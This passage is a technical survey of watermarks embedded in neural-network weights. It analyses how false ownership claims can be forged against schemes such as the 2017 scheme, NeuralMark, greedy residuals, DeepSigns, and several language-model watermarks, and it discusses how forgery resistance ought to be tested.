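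### A forger who would break the generator

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose Bob has an efficient program that takes a picture with a valid mark and finds a seed, not necessarily Alice's, whose mark the detector accepts. The program only has to succeed with non-negligible probability. Li and Chang show how to turn this program into a test of the generator.

The tester receives a list of 1s and −1s and must decide whether it came from the generator or from a truly random source. She makes up a picture, adds the list to it as a mark, and runs Bob's program on the result. She answers "generator" if the program finds a seed that passes and "random" otherwise.

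When the list is truly random, there is almost certainly no seed to find. The chance that the detector accepts any particular valid mark shrinks exponentially as n grows, roughly as e⁻ᶜⁿ for some positive constant c. There are at most 2ᵐ valid marks, so the chance that it accepts at least one of them is below

2ᵐ × e⁻ᶜⁿ, with m = √n

For large n, the exponential is much larger than the number of marks, so even a forger with unlimited computing power would fail, and the tester almost always outputs "random".

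When the list comes from the generator, she has marked the picture just as Alice would, so Bob's program finds a passing seed with its usual success rate.

If that rate is 1%, the tester answers "generator" for about 1% of the generator's lists and practically none of the random ones. No efficient test can have even this small an advantage against a secure generator, so Bob's program can't exist unless the generator is insecure.

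The proof also requires the seed to be much shorter than the mark. If there were too many valid marks, some would fit a picture by chance, and the tester couldn't conclude anything when Bob's program found one. Li and Chang suspected that longer seeds, such as m = n/2, would also be safe, but their proof doesn't cover them.

### How large the numbers have to be

The proof concerns what happens as n grows without limit, and the constants in the paper give poor protection at ordinary sizes. For a picture of a million numbers, the total for an unrelated mark has a standard deviation of about 1,000, and the threshold is 5,000. A random seed passes about once in 3.5 million tries, so Bob could find one that passes in seconds or minutes, even though the seed is 1,000 bits long.

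The false-alarm rate falls roughly as e^(−n/80,000). When n is about seven million, the rate is near 2⁻¹²⁸, and searching for a valid mark that fits is hopeless. The proof needs a much larger n, because it requires that probably no such mark exists. With m = √n, the number of seeds times the false-alarm rate doesn't fall below one until n is about three billion.

Li and Memon (2007), in *Practical Security of Non-Invertible Watermarking Schemes*, took up this problem and used a slightly weaker notion of security that allows an exact analysis of the parameters. Kang, Huang and colleagues (2009), in *Non-ambiguity of blind watermarking*, give a simple rule. If the detector's threshold is a × n, the mark's length should satisfy

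n ≥ 1.39 × m/a²

The constant 1.39 is 2 ln 2, which comes from setting the number of seeds, 2ᵐ, times the false-alarm rate, e^(−na²/2), equal to one. With Li and Chang's threshold of a = 1/200 and a 128-bit seed, n must be at least about 7.1 million. Making the mark and the threshold ten times as strong reduces this to about 71,000 but alters the image more. The rule allows the seed length to grow in proportion to n rather than √n, as *Achieving non-ambiguity of quantization based watermarking* also proposes.

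By the same comparison, a 128-bit seed is slightly too long for the 2017 decoder with a fixed signature and a pass mark of 226 bits, because about four of the possible seeds should pass. With a 100-bit seed, it is unlikely that any would pass.

Li and Chang's proof doesn't carry over directly to network weights, however. They could calculate the false-alarm rate because they assumed that pictures consist of independent, normally distributed numbers, and trained weights aren't distributed that way. Treating the output of a hash as random avoids the problem, because the chance of a match then doesn't depend on how the weights are distributed.

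### NeuralMark

The scheme that Yao and colleagues call NeuralMark hashes the key to get the signature and also uses the signature to choose which weights carry it. To mark a network, Alice does the following:

1. She draws a random key X and computes the signature b = H(X). The hash function is SHAKE-256, a public standard that can produce output of any length. She may add text, such as her name, to the input.
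2. She lists the weights of the chosen layer in order, writes the signature repeatedly underneath, and keeps only the weights above a 1. She repeats this on the weights that remain, for an agreed number of rounds.
3. She averages the surviving weights in groups to get the host vector.
4. She trains the network with the embedding loss until the key extracts b from the host vector.

Each round removes about half of the weights. Yao and colleagues used four rounds for image classifiers, which leaves about one weight in 16. About 2,300 weights would remain from a layer of 36,864, the size used in the main 2017 experiment.

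The paper's illustration has 16 weights and a four-bit signature. If Alice's signature is 1010, the first round keeps the odd-numbered weights, and the next keeps weights 1, 5, 9 and 13. If Bob's is 0110, he ends up with weights 3, 6, 11 and 14. Alice and Bob share no weights, so a mark that Bob trains into his weights is less likely to damage hers. In a large layer, after four rounds, Bob's selection is expected to include about one in 16 of Alice's weights.

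To verify a claim, the judge repeats the selection, the averaging and the decoding. The claim passes if the detection rate reaches the pass mark and the signature equals the hash of the key. Bob can't use the 2019 attack because every adjustment to his key changes both the signature he needs and the weights he has to extract it from.

### The bound and the 88.28% threshold

For a signature of n bits and a pass mark ρ, Yao and colleagues bound the chance that a forged key passes by

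2⁻ⁿ × Σᵢ C(n, i), summed from i = 0 to n − ⌈ρn⌉

Here i counts the wrong bits, and ⌈ρn⌉ is the required number of matches, rounded up. The proof assumes the hash output is uniform, so each of Bob's bits matches the extracted bit with probability 1/2. The formula adds the probabilities of every acceptable number of errors.

Yao and colleagues set a pass mark of 88.28%, or 226 of 256 bits, for which the sum is about 2⁻¹²⁶, slightly above their stated bound of 2⁻¹²⁸. Their 2026 conference version sets the pass mark at 88.29%, which requires 227 matches and gives about 2⁻¹²⁹, so the stated bound is correct for that version.

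Trying many keys does not help a forger in practice. The bound applies to a single key, and trying n keys multiplies his chance by at most n. Even at 10¹⁸ tries a second, he would need nearly three trillion years on average to reach 226 matches.

More seriously, the proof treats the extracted bits as independent of the hash, but in NeuralMark the hash selects the weights that the decoder extracts the bits from. Suppose a layer has two weights, 1 and −1, there is one round of selection, and the key's two rows are the single numbers 1 and −1. If the key's hash is 10, the judge keeps the weight 1, the sums are 1 and −1, and the decoder reads 10. If the hash is 01, the judge keeps the weight −1, the sums are −1 and 1, and the decoder reads 01. The key passes in both cases, whereas independent bits would match the hash only a quarter of the time.

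In a real layer, the averaging and four rounds of selection scramble this relationship. It isn't known whether a forger could design a key that exploits what remains. A simple fix would be to hash the key twice, with a different label each time, and use one result as the signature and the other to select the weights. For any key, the extracted bits would then be independent of the signature, and the bound would follow from the assumption about the hash.

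### Fixing every choice in advance

The judge also has to know which layer to read, how many rounds of selection to run and what pass mark to apply. Yao and colleagues list all three as inputs to the verification procedure. If the claimant supplies them, Bob can try each key with many settings.

Letting Bob choose among a few settings does little harm when the false-alarm rate is tiny. If he can choose among 20 layers and 10 possible numbers of rounds, he gets 200 tries from each key, which raises his chance of a match per key from about 2⁻¹²⁶ to about 2⁻¹¹⁸. But in the 64-bit scheme that accepts 48 matches, the same choice would reduce his search from 26,000 keys to about 130.

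Some choices are much more dangerous:

- **The signature length.** SHAKE-256 can produce as few bits as the user wants. If Bob may claim an eight-bit signature, all eight bits have to match to reach 88.28%, and one key in 256 will pass.
- **The hash function.** If Bob may supply his own, he can run the 2019 attack and then write a function that turns his finished key into his signature. The rules have to name a public standard.
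- **The pass mark.** A claimant who can explain away 76 wrong bits as damage needs only a night of searching.
- **The choice of weights.** Yao and colleagues show that hashing the key gives no protection if the claimant can freely select which weights to read.

In one example, Bob is free to choose which of the network's weights make up the host vector. His key is a 256-by-256 matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else, and he hashes it to get his signature. With this key, each bit the decoder extracts depends only on the sign of one number in the host vector, so Bob selects a positive weight wherever the signature has a 1 and a negative weight wherever it has a 0. The decoder then extracts exactly his signature, and Bob doesn't have to search or change any weights in the network. NeuralMark prevents this by using the signature to determine which weights are selected.

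The rules for these choices must be set before anyone makes a claim. Alice may keep her layer secret until then, but she should record it along with her key. Otherwise the judge has to count every layer she could have named as another try, as for Bob.

### Training in a second mark

Hashing does not stop Bob from marking the stolen network in the ordinary way. He can draw a key, hash it, and fine-tune the network until it carries the resulting signature. His key passes both parts of the test because he followed the same procedure as Alice. In their overwriting experiments, Yao and colleagues measured a 100% detection rate for the thief's new mark.

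Embedding his own watermark takes Bob more work than forging a key, since he needs training data and has to keep the network accurate. It also changes the weights, so Alice can present her own copy of the network, which lacks Bob's watermark. That defense failed against the 2019 attack, but if the signature is a hash of the key and the threshold for a match is strict, Bob can't expect to find a key that works on her copy.

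Alice's answer still depends on her mark surviving in Bob's copy. Yao and colleagues gave the thief's embedding loss 1,000 times its usual weight while they retrained a ResNet-18 from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. The decoder still read all of the NeuralMark owner's bits correctly, compared with 53.90% for the 2017 watermark. Higher learning rates damaged the owner's watermark more. At 0.01, its detection rate fell to 92.18%, still above the pass mark. At 0.1 it fell to 50.78%, but the network's accuracy also fell, from more than 93% at the lowest rate to 75.2%.

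If Alice never marked her network, Bob's mark may be the only one in the dispute. A hash shows that he didn't fit his key to finished weights, but it doesn't show when he trained his mark or who trained the network before that. The judge needs outside evidence of those facts, such as a timestamp or a trusted third party's signature.

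## Forgery tests on later watermarking schemes

Yao and colleagues tested four weight watermarks against a forger who is not allowed to change the network. The first was the 2017 scheme. The second was their own NeuralMark, which derives the signature from a hash of the key. The third, which they call VoteMark, comes from Li and colleagues' paper on information capacity and settles each bit by a majority vote. The fourth, from *Watermarking Deep Neural Networks with Greedy Residuals* (Liu, Weng and Zhu, 2021), reads the signature from a layer's largest weights without using a key.

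One forgery test used ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, marked with 256-bit signatures. With the weights frozen, the test measured how much of a counterfeit signature the decoder detected. A forgery needed 226 matching bits, or 88.28%, to pass.

| Scheme | What the forger submitted | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 scheme | A random signature and a key fitted to it | 100% | 100% |
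| VoteMark | A random signature and a key fitted to it | 100% | 100% |
| Greedy residuals | Ten random signatures | 50.70% | 52.85% |
| NeuralMark | Ten random signatures | 48.56% | 49.41% |

The 2017 scheme and VoteMark failed the forgery tests completely. Greedy residuals and NeuralMark were far from accepting a forgery, but the forger put much less effort into attacking them.

### A vote over noisy copies

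Li and colleagues used voting to protect the mark against removal. A thief who wants to keep the network accurate changes the weights only until the decoder stops finding Alice's signature, so slightly different weights may still give the right bits. The judge therefore makes many copies of the disputed network, adds random noise to each copy's weights, and runs the decoder on each with the claimant's key. Each bit takes the value that most copies give. Alice can prepare for this by averaging the embedding loss over several noisy copies during training.

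None of this restricts the key, so Bob can fit one as before. He only has to make his margins wide enough that the noise rarely flips a bit. In the earlier example, he shifted a row to (0.674, 2.130, −1.065, 0.239), which gave a margin of 0.1. If the noise in each host number has a standard deviation of 0.04, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 0.04 times the row's length of 2.49, or about 0.1. Bob's bit is then correct in about 84% of the copies, and a majority vote over 100 copies is practically certain to be correct.

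Multiplying the row by ten would not help the forger, because the noise in the sum would grow by the same factor. The forger has to turn the row towards the host vector instead, which the 2019 attack does anyway.

Yao and colleagues describe VoteMark this way, with noise added to the weights. Li and colleagues recommend a different version, in which the judge leaves the network unchanged and adds noise to the key. They train a small generator to produce key noise that affects the embedding loss in about the same way as weight noise. This version also works for watermarks that a judge can check only by querying the model. A forged key with wide margins should pass that vote too.

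The 100% scores are based on the assumption that the judge accepts any matrix as a key. Li and colleagues describe the key as a pseudorandomly generated matrix with a bias. A judge who required claimants to produce the key's seed would reject Bob's fitted key under either scheme.

### Reading the largest weights

The decoder for greedy residuals first averages groups of neighbouring weights and arranges the averages in a table. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the decoder then keeps the half of each row with the largest absolute values, averages those values and reads the sign of the result as one bit. If a row is (0.5, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1), the decoder keeps 0.5 and −0.3, whose average is 0.1, and reads a 1. Averaging all four numbers would have given −0.025 and a 0. The scheme works for an honest owner. Yan, Pan and colleagues reran the scheme's published code for *Rethinking White-Box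 Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023) and recovered every bit from a ResNet-18.

Liu, Weng and Zhu argue that leaving out the key makes counterfeits hard to produce, because Bob has nothing to fit to the frozen weights. Once the judge has fixed the layer and the settings, the decoder can output only one string, and in Alice's network that string is her signature. A random counterfeit matches her signature in about half of the positions.

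Anyone who has the weights can read Alice's signature and present it as his own, so the signature has to identify her, for instance by being a hash of her name. Chen and colleagues tested the scheme with a string of random bits, which would not show who embedded it.

If Bob may choose the layer, he can also read a string from a layer that Alice did not mark and claim it as his signature, with a perfect match. This is a weaker forgery than a fitted key, because he can't choose the string or widen its margins without changing the weights. A judge could prevent it by fixing the layer beforehand or by requiring a signature that identifies the claimant. Yao and colleagues' tests with random signatures did not cover copying or reading a string from another layer.

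Leaving out the key also makes the mark easy to overwrite. When Yao and colleagues trained a second signature into the marked layer at the lowest strength they tried, the decoder recovered all of the thief's bits but only 48.82% of the owner's. The same attack left the 2017 mark intact. Two owners with separate keys can read different strings from the same layer, but greedy residuals can encode only one string.

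### Ten random signatures

A random signature matches 128 bits on average and would need to match 98 more to pass, which is more than 12 standard deviations above the average. Ten attempts therefore had practically no chance of success, regardless of how strong the scheme was. Even the 2017 scheme would have scored about 50% if the forger had submitted a random key with each random signature.

The reported scores must be averages, since 50.70% of 256 is not a whole number of bits. An average over ten random signatures has a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Three of the four scores are within 1.5 points of 50%. The fourth, 52.85%, is a little high for chance, but it amounts to about 135 matching bits, 91 short of the pass mark.

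Yao and colleagues submitted random signatures because they saw nothing for a forger to optimise. Greedy residuals have no key, and a hash has no gradient to follow. But attacks that don't use gradient descent remain possible. Against NeuralMark, for instance, Bob could look for keys that exploit the way the hash also selects the weights. When Yao and colleagues varied the number of selection rounds, they omitted the forgery test because they considered the filter resistant to forgery.

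A better test would give the forger a fixed number of tries and report his best score. If the bits extracted by NeuralMark are independent of the hash, as its security proof assumes, the binomial formula predicts roughly these results:

| Keys tried | Best match expected |
|---|---|
| 10 | 140 bits (55%) |
| 1 million | 166 bits (65%) |
| 1 trillion | 184 bits (72%) |

A forger who did much better than the average of ten random attempts would have found a weakness in the scheme. If skilled attackers did no better, that would support the proof's assumption, which the average alone can't do.

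### Changing the network to fit a new signature

In Chen and colleagues' attack on the 2017 scheme, the forger inserts a block into the network and trains it, along with a few existing parameters, on 10% of the images. The forger can optimise these parameters even when a scheme has no key. Chen and colleagues also used the attack on greedy residuals and DeepSigns.

The block passes the parameters through a two-layer neural network and adds the result to their original values. After training, Bob can calculate the new values once, store them in the usual place and discard the block, so the network's structure does not have to change.

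DeepSigns applies its secret matrix to averaged activations (a layer's outputs for a set of secret images) instead of averaged weights. As Bellafqira and Coatrieux describe it, the owner chooses the images by fitting a set of bell-shaped clusters to the activations produced by the training images, then secretly selecting some clusters and images that belong to them. The judge averages the activations for each selected cluster, and each average gives its own set of bits. While training the network, the owner adds one loss term that moves the averages towards the right bits and another that keeps the clusters apart.

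For example, suppose two secret images from one cluster produce the activations (0.8, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Their average is (0.7, 0.2, 0.2). If a row of the matrix is (1, −2, −0.5), the sum is 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the bit is 1.

Chen and colleagues used images from a single class and the 512 activations just before the network's last layer. Their forger trained the block together with the scale and shift values of an earlier normalisation layer, which adjusts the size of the activations. This training changed the averages until the decoder produced the forger's signature.

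| Scheme | Network and images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss in points | New signature detected | Bits different from the owner's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 scheme | Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 90.11% | 89.77% | 0.34 | 100% | 45.31% |
| DeepSigns | Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 91.30% | 91.15% | 0.15 | 100% | 37.50% |
| Greedy residuals | ResNet-18, Caltech-256 | 54.98% | 54.37% | 0.61 | 100% | 49.22% |

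The result for greedy residuals is the most important, because Bob can forge a claim on the other two without training data if he is allowed to choose his own key. It also shows that the 50% scores in the frozen-weight test are weak evidence about what a forger who can retrain could do. The attack took a moderate amount of computation. For greedy residuals and DeepSigns, it needed 200 passes over a tenth of the images, compared with 200 passes over all of them in the original training.

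The paper and its supplement differ on which parameters the forger trained in the attack on greedy residuals. The supplement says that the attack updated only the block and the normalisation values, while the main paper says that the forger also trained the parameters carrying the watermark. The main paper is probably correct, because the decoder reads the convolutional weights, and freezing those would have left the owner's signature in place. For DeepSigns, the forged signature matched the owner's in 62.5% of places, which is puzzling because two independent random signatures of 256 bits would match that often only about once in 25,000 pairs. Even so, 62.5% is far too low for one signature to pass as the other.

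Unlike the 2019 attack, this forgery puts Bob's signature in a network that he altered, not in the one Alice released. If the judge looks for his greedy-residuals signature in Alice's copy, only 50.78% of the bits will match, compared with 100% after the 2019 attack. Alice can therefore produce a version of the network that carries her mark but not Bob's.

Bob may be able to do the same to her. Greedy residuals give only one string per layer, so his new signature must have replaced hers, and each of them has a copy with only one signature. The layers he froze would still be identical in both copies, which would show that one network came from the other, but not which came first.

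Chen and colleagues report how much the owner's and forger's signatures differ for the 2017 scheme and DeepSigns, but not whether the owner could still read hers. The forger's signature replaced hers if he used her secret matrix, but both could be present if he used his own.

### Language-model weights

The frozen-weight attack doesn't depend on what a network was trained to do. If the decoder is linear and Bob can choose any key, he can fit one to a language model's weights as easily as to an image classifier's. Yao and colleagues embedded NeuralMark in two small GPT-2 language models and detected the owner's signature at a 100% detection rate, but they report forgery results only for ResNet-18.

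*SEAL* (2025) includes a forgery test on larger language models. It watermarks models fine-tuned with LoRA, which adds the product of two small matrices, B and A, to a large matrix of existing weights. The watermark places a secret matrix, called a passport, between B and A. The owner has two passports, C and Cₚ, and the model must perform about equally well with either.

The test assumes that Bob has already managed to split the published weights into B, C and A, and now needs a counterfeit of the other passport. The judge compares the model's scores on commonsense questions:

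| Model | Score with C | Score with Cₚ | Difference allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 82.2 | 82.7 | 0.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 84.2 | 87.9 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-2B | 76.3 | 76.6 | 0.3 |

A counterfeit had to be more than 60% similar to the genuine Cₚ to stay within the tolerance. *SEAL* concludes that this is practically impossible for a forger who hasn't seen Cₚ.

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The allowed difference is the gap between the owner's two scores, so it is more than twelve times as large for Mistral-7B as for Gemma-2B. More importantly, measuring how performance falls as a counterfeit becomes less similar to Cₚ doesn't rule out that a very different passport would also work. Chen and colleagues found such substitutes for image classifiers by training on a small part of the data. A similar search on a language model would be a much stronger test.

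Guo and colleagues, who mark a language model's embedding table, address two forgery strategies by argument rather than experiment. In one, Bob adds a second mark to Alice's model. In the other, he works backwards from her model to a false original, as in Craver's attack on image watermarks. They argue that Alice's mark would remain detectable in both cases. But the owner's mark also remained detectable in Craver's attack, and that did not settle who owned the image. Neither strategy involves fitting a new key to frozen weights.

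Some newer schemes hide the mark in a language model's internal behaviour. One is *SEAL* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the other paper with that short title. It uses facts the model already knows, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and edits the model so that the internal representation of "Paris" points towards one of two secret vectors, which stand for 0 and 1. Dai, Li and colleagues embedded up to 1,024 bits. With access to the weights, they misread an average of 0.95% of the bits after five kinds of removal attack. They mention false ownership claims in their threat model, but list only attacks meant to remove the mark.

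If Bob may choose the facts and vectors, he could draw two vectors and search for facts whose representations already align with the right vector. If each fact has an even chance of matching, he would need to try about two facts per bit. The alignment would probably be weak, and a judge could demand closer alignment, but Bob might achieve this by fitting the vectors to the representations.

*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) includes forgery in its threat model. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. The method gives each customer a slightly different copy of the model, in which secret trigger phrases lead the router to experts that encode the customer's identity. Across five models, it identified the right customer with up to 100% accuracy from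 the weights and at least 98.8% from the outputs.

To forge a claim of the 2019 kind, Bob would choose his own trigger phrases, record which experts the router selects and present the result as his code. The owner compares suspect models with a secret, unmarked base model, which could expose him. The router would probably select much the same experts for his phrases in the base model, which would suggest that nobody had trained his code into the copy. The judge would first have to accept that the base model is genuine.

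## From surviving removal to being unique

In 2017, Uchida and colleagues set five requirements for weight watermarks, none of which gave designers a reason to test for forgery. They took the list from image watermarking and rewrote two entries, fidelity and robustness, to suit networks. The table shows how they tested each requirement and how well Bob's forged mark meets it.

| Requirement | Meaning | Test in the 2017 paper | Bob's forged mark |
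|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The network does its task as well as it would without the mark | Error with and without a mark | No effect, since the weights stay the same |
| Robustness | The mark survives fine-tuning and compression | Bits read after fine-tuning and pruning | All bits correct after fine-tuning |
| Capacity | The mark can hold a large amount of information | Signatures of 256 to 2,048 bits | Any length |
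| Security | Unauthorised people cannot access, read or modify the mark | Histograms of the weights | No trace in the weights |
| Efficiency | Embedding and reading are fast | None | 50 seconds in the 2019 test |

The security requirement comes closest to ruling out forgery, but Bob makes another mark without accessing, reading or modifying Alice's. The histograms tested only whether a thief who looked at the weights would notice a mark.

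Uchida and colleagues listed several problems for future work, including overwriting, better detection of hidden marks, and thieves who change a network's structure. Their list omitted the attack of fitting a second key to the same weights, although Craver and his co-authors had published the equivalent attack on images twenty years earlier.

Fan and colleagues applied that older argument to neural networks. Citing the work on images, they wrote that "robust watermarks do not necessarily imply the ability to establish ownership". A removal test shows that Alice's evidence lasts, but to establish ownership, it must also be evidence that only she could have produced. Making the mark more durable doesn't help, because Bob's forged signature survived fine-tuning as well as her real one did.

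Fan and colleagues also applied the argument to existing defences. One earlier scheme's mark had survived overwriting, but they objected that the thief's mark was still there too, so the scheme had not settled who owned the network. The designers of trigger-image watermarks had assumed a judge could tell a thief's new images from the owner's. Fan and colleagues replied that a judge often can't, and their own forged images looked almost the same as the genuine ones.

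Some later papers call the missing property uniqueness. A watermark is unique if only the owner can present a key and signature that verify on the model. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *Black-Box Watermark Method Based on Vision Reasoning* that a forged mark makes the genuine one no longer unique, and Guo and colleagues describe ambiguity attacks in the same way.

### Chance matches, forgeries and removal

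A low false-alarm rate, resistance to forgery, robustness and security are separate properties, and a watermarking scheme can have any one of them without the others. People often treat a low false-alarm rate as proof that a watermark is hard to forge, or robustness as proof that it is secure.

The false-alarm rate is the chance of a match when someone chose the key and signature independently of the model. Forgery resistance concerns a claimant who has studied the model and chooses a key and signature to fit it. Robustness concerns an attacker who changes the weights while Alice's key and signature stay the same.

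The 2017 scheme has a tiny false-alarm rate when the key is random. But that rate is an average over all possible keys, and Bob picks one of the rare keys that trigger a false alarm.

If a court accepts only seed-generated keys and registered names, Bob can no longer forge a claim, but Alice's mark is no harder to remove, because the rule doesn't change her network. A thief can still erase the mark by training a strong enough second one into the network, as Yao and colleagues found.

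The 2017 scheme can also be robust and still have a very high false-alarm rate. Suppose Alice uses a direct key, in which each bit is the sign of one host number, and a signature of all ones. If about 95% of the host numbers are positive in most networks of this type, most of her mark is there before she trains it in. That makes the mark hard to remove, but it also means that an unrelated network will match about 243 of her 256 bits and pass.

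Zhang, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *LineageMark*, measured a real case of this kind. They embedded four marks, one after another, in a small language model, fine-tuning it between marks, and then read the marks with right and wrong keys. With ELLMark, an earlier watermark for language models, the right keys matched 80.47% of the bits on average and the wrong keys 76.56%. At a threshold of 75%, 176 of 200 claims made with random wrong keys passed.

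Jian Liu and colleagues showed in 2024 that a dishonest accuser can also prepare evidence in advance that will match models other people train independently.

### Whether a second mark is enough

Fan and colleagues consider ownership in doubt as soon as two marks verify on one network. Yao and colleagues require more of an attacker, who succeeds only by forging a mark without changing the weights, or by removing the owner's mark and embedding another while keeping the network accurate.

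The two groups agree about the 2019 attack but disagree about a thief who retrains the network to add a mark while leaving the owner's in place. Yao and colleagues argue that this thief loses, because only the owner can produce a copy with a single mark.

This is a good argument if Alice's mark survives the retraining, but a determined thief can often prevent that. In one of their own experiments, Yao and colleagues attacked VoteMark, the scheme that decides each bit by majority vote, while retraining a ResNet-18 from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100:

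| Strength of the thief's mark | Owner's mark detected | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.43% | 72.97% |
| 10 | 98.04% | 72.08% |
| 50 | 97.26% | 72.38% |
| 100 | 93.75% | 72.72% |
| 1,000 | 56.64% | 70.73% |

The owner's mark passes at the first four strengths and fails at the last, where the thief's model loses about two points of accuracy. The mark also failed at a learning rate five times the lowest one tested, with detection falling to 71.09% and accuracy at 71.11%. Alice and the thief then each have a copy with a single mark.

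Alice has to reveal her key to prove her claim, and Bob can use the key to see exactly which sums to push across zero. If he hasn't yet handed over his files, he can train her bits away and present the result as his original. The judge can prevent this by taking copies of both sides' models before either side reveals a key.

Guo and colleagues use a stricter version of the same rule, favouring the claimant who can produce both the unmarked original and a copy with a single mark. Their scheme for language models shows how a forger might use this rule against the owner.

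Guo and colleagues' detector checks 50 places in the model's embedding table. At each place it applies a secret rearrangement from the claimant's key and computes a score. The place counts if its score ranks in the top 20% against random rearrangements. With a pass mark of 30 places, a random key passes about seven times in ten billion. They calculate that among 100,000 users, the chance that any wrong key passes is 0.007%.

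That calculation doesn't cover a claimant who chooses the rearrangement for each place separately. A random rearrangement has a one in five chance of ranking in the top 20%. If the judge accepts whatever Bob supplies, Bob can keep drawing rearrangements for each place until one ranks high enough for that place to count. This takes about five draws per place, or 250 in all.

In the single-user version of the scheme, Alice changes only the rows of the table that carry her mark. If Bob forges a key using other rows, it will probably also work on her unmarked original. He can then argue that she added her mark to his model, because the original contains only his. A rule that favors the person whose mark appears alone in a copy would therefore help Bob. Guo and colleagues did not test this case.

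Zhang and colleagues watermark models that pass through several developers. Each developer fine-tunes the model and adds a mark, and the final model should contain all of them, so a second mark isn't a sign of theft. A forger only has to pass as one more contributor. The earlier developers can show copies without his mark, but that doesn't prove he forged it, because a genuine late contributor's mark would be missing from those copies too.

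Fan and colleagues' criterion is therefore too broad when the thief retrains, because the surviving copies may show which mark came first. Yao and colleagues' criterion is reasonable in that situation, but under it Alice's case depends on the files she kept as well as on her watermark.

### How to measure a forgery

The most common measure is the detection rate of the forged signature. A rate of 100% is clear evidence that a scheme is forgeable. A rate near 50% is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the scheme is strong or that the attack was weak, as when Yao and colleagues tested their own scheme with ten random signatures.

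Chen and colleagues also reported how many bits of the forged signature differed from the owner's. This shows that the attacker did not just recover the owner's signature, which matters most for schemes without a key. The count is less informative for keyed schemes, because two people with separate keys could both choose all ones as their signature.

Some papers calculate the pass mark from the probability of a chance match, as Yao and colleagues did for their 88.28%, but others don't. Liu, Hu and colleagues, whose scheme marks image generators, require a similarity score of at least 0.9 between the model's output and a hashed picture. They chose 0.9 because two images with that score look nearly identical, which doesn't show how likely a false claim is to pass. *FLClear* (2025), a scheme for models that several clients train together, has the judge look at a reconstructed picture as well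 as a similarity score, to avoid relying on an arbitrary statistical threshold. But a person deciding whether two pictures match also applies a threshold, and its error rate is unknown.

Liu and colleagues, who watermark mixture-of-experts language models, accept each part of the decoded code only if it fits the suspect model better than it fits their unmarked base model. This protects innocent developers against chance matches, but it doesn't test what a forger could do.

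The random-key test in *LineageMark* shows why the number of tries matters. Each signature bit is the sign of a sum of many weights, and a hash of the contributor's key determines which weights to add and which to subtract. Zhang and colleagues used 32-bit signatures and accepted a claim if at least 24 bits matched. They tried 50 random keys against each of four signatures and accepted one claim out of 200, or 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.09% to 2.78%.

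If the bits from a wrong key behave like coin tosses, the binomial formula gives a false-alarm rate of 0.35%, which fits that result. At that rate, a forger who keeps trying keys needs about 286 attempts on average. Reading a signature took eight seconds on the smallest model and 39 seconds on the largest, so those attempts would take about 38 minutes and three hours respectively. Zhang and colleagues note that checking many candidates can multiply the risk of a false alarm by the number of candidates. With 100 innocent candidates, the chance that at least one passes is about 30%.

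A longer signature would largely solve this. Zhang and colleagues also embedded 512 bits and read them all back correctly. With the same 75% pass mark, the chance that a random key passes is below 2⁻⁹⁶.

Even then, the test would cover only signatures that someone else had fixed. The verifier in *LineageMark* takes a key and a claimed signature. If Bob may supply both, he can read a signature off the weights and pass on the first try. A fair test therefore has to state which inputs the claimant controls.

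It also has to state what the forger knows. It should assume he knows at least the whole scheme, since designers publish their methods. *CHIP* (2025) considers a stronger forger, who has the owner's genuine passport and looks for a different one close to it. This threat is realistic because an owner who has won one dispute may have shown her passport to the other side, and Fan and colleagues were already worried about former employees.

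Any repair step before decoding needs the same care. Riaño and colleagues watermark spiking neural networks, and a thief can scramble their mark by duplicating and shuffling a layer's channels. Reading the scrambled mark directly gets 56.2% of the bits wrong. For shuffled networks, their verifier restores the order by pairing channels that respond alike. They ran a control to check that this step matches channels by their behaviour rather than searching for an order that happens to fit the signature.

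Such a search would make the test worthless. A layer of 128 channels has 128! possible orders, or about 2⁷¹⁶. If each order gave a random-looking string, then for any model and any 256-bit signature, some order would almost certainly match. A repair step should therefore never use the claimant's key or signature.

Research on watermarks in generated text has similar problems. *MarkSec* (2026) found that studies of attacks on text watermarks rarely use the same detector calibration or definitions of success, and it proposes a common benchmark for removal, forgery and theft of the watermark's secrets. Research on weight watermarks would also benefit from a common benchmark.

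### What papers from 2025 and 2026 test

Four recent papers on weight watermarks, three of them about language models, show how uneven the evidence is:

| Paper | Models | Evidence about false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Image classifiers and GPT-2 | Keys fitted to frozen weights for two schemes, ten random signatures for two others |
| *SEAL*, for LoRA | LLaMA-2, Mistral and Gemma | Model scores with counterfeit passports |
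| Zhang and colleagues | OPT | 200 trials with random keys |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3, Phi-3 and Gemma | An argument, with no experiment |

Two of the four papers, Yao and colleagues' and *SEAL*, report a forgery test. The other two report robustness experiments, but none against a forger who studies the model. All four cover false claims to some extent, but four papers are too few to estimate how common forgery tests are in the field.

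The two papers without a forgery test put far more work into removal. Zhang and colleagues tried five kinds of lightweight fine-tuning, two levels of quantisation, three levels of pruning and learning rates up to 10,000 times the lowest. Guo and colleagues pruned up to 90% of the neurons, fine-tuned on up to 100,000 examples and simulated up to eight customers averaging their copies to blur the marks. They also compared their scheme with two others on seven kinds of attack, none of which was forgery.

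Dai and colleagues, who hide a watermark in a language model's representations of facts, ask for four properties: effectiveness, fidelity, efficiency and robustness. These are close to the 2017 list, and a forged watermark could have all four.

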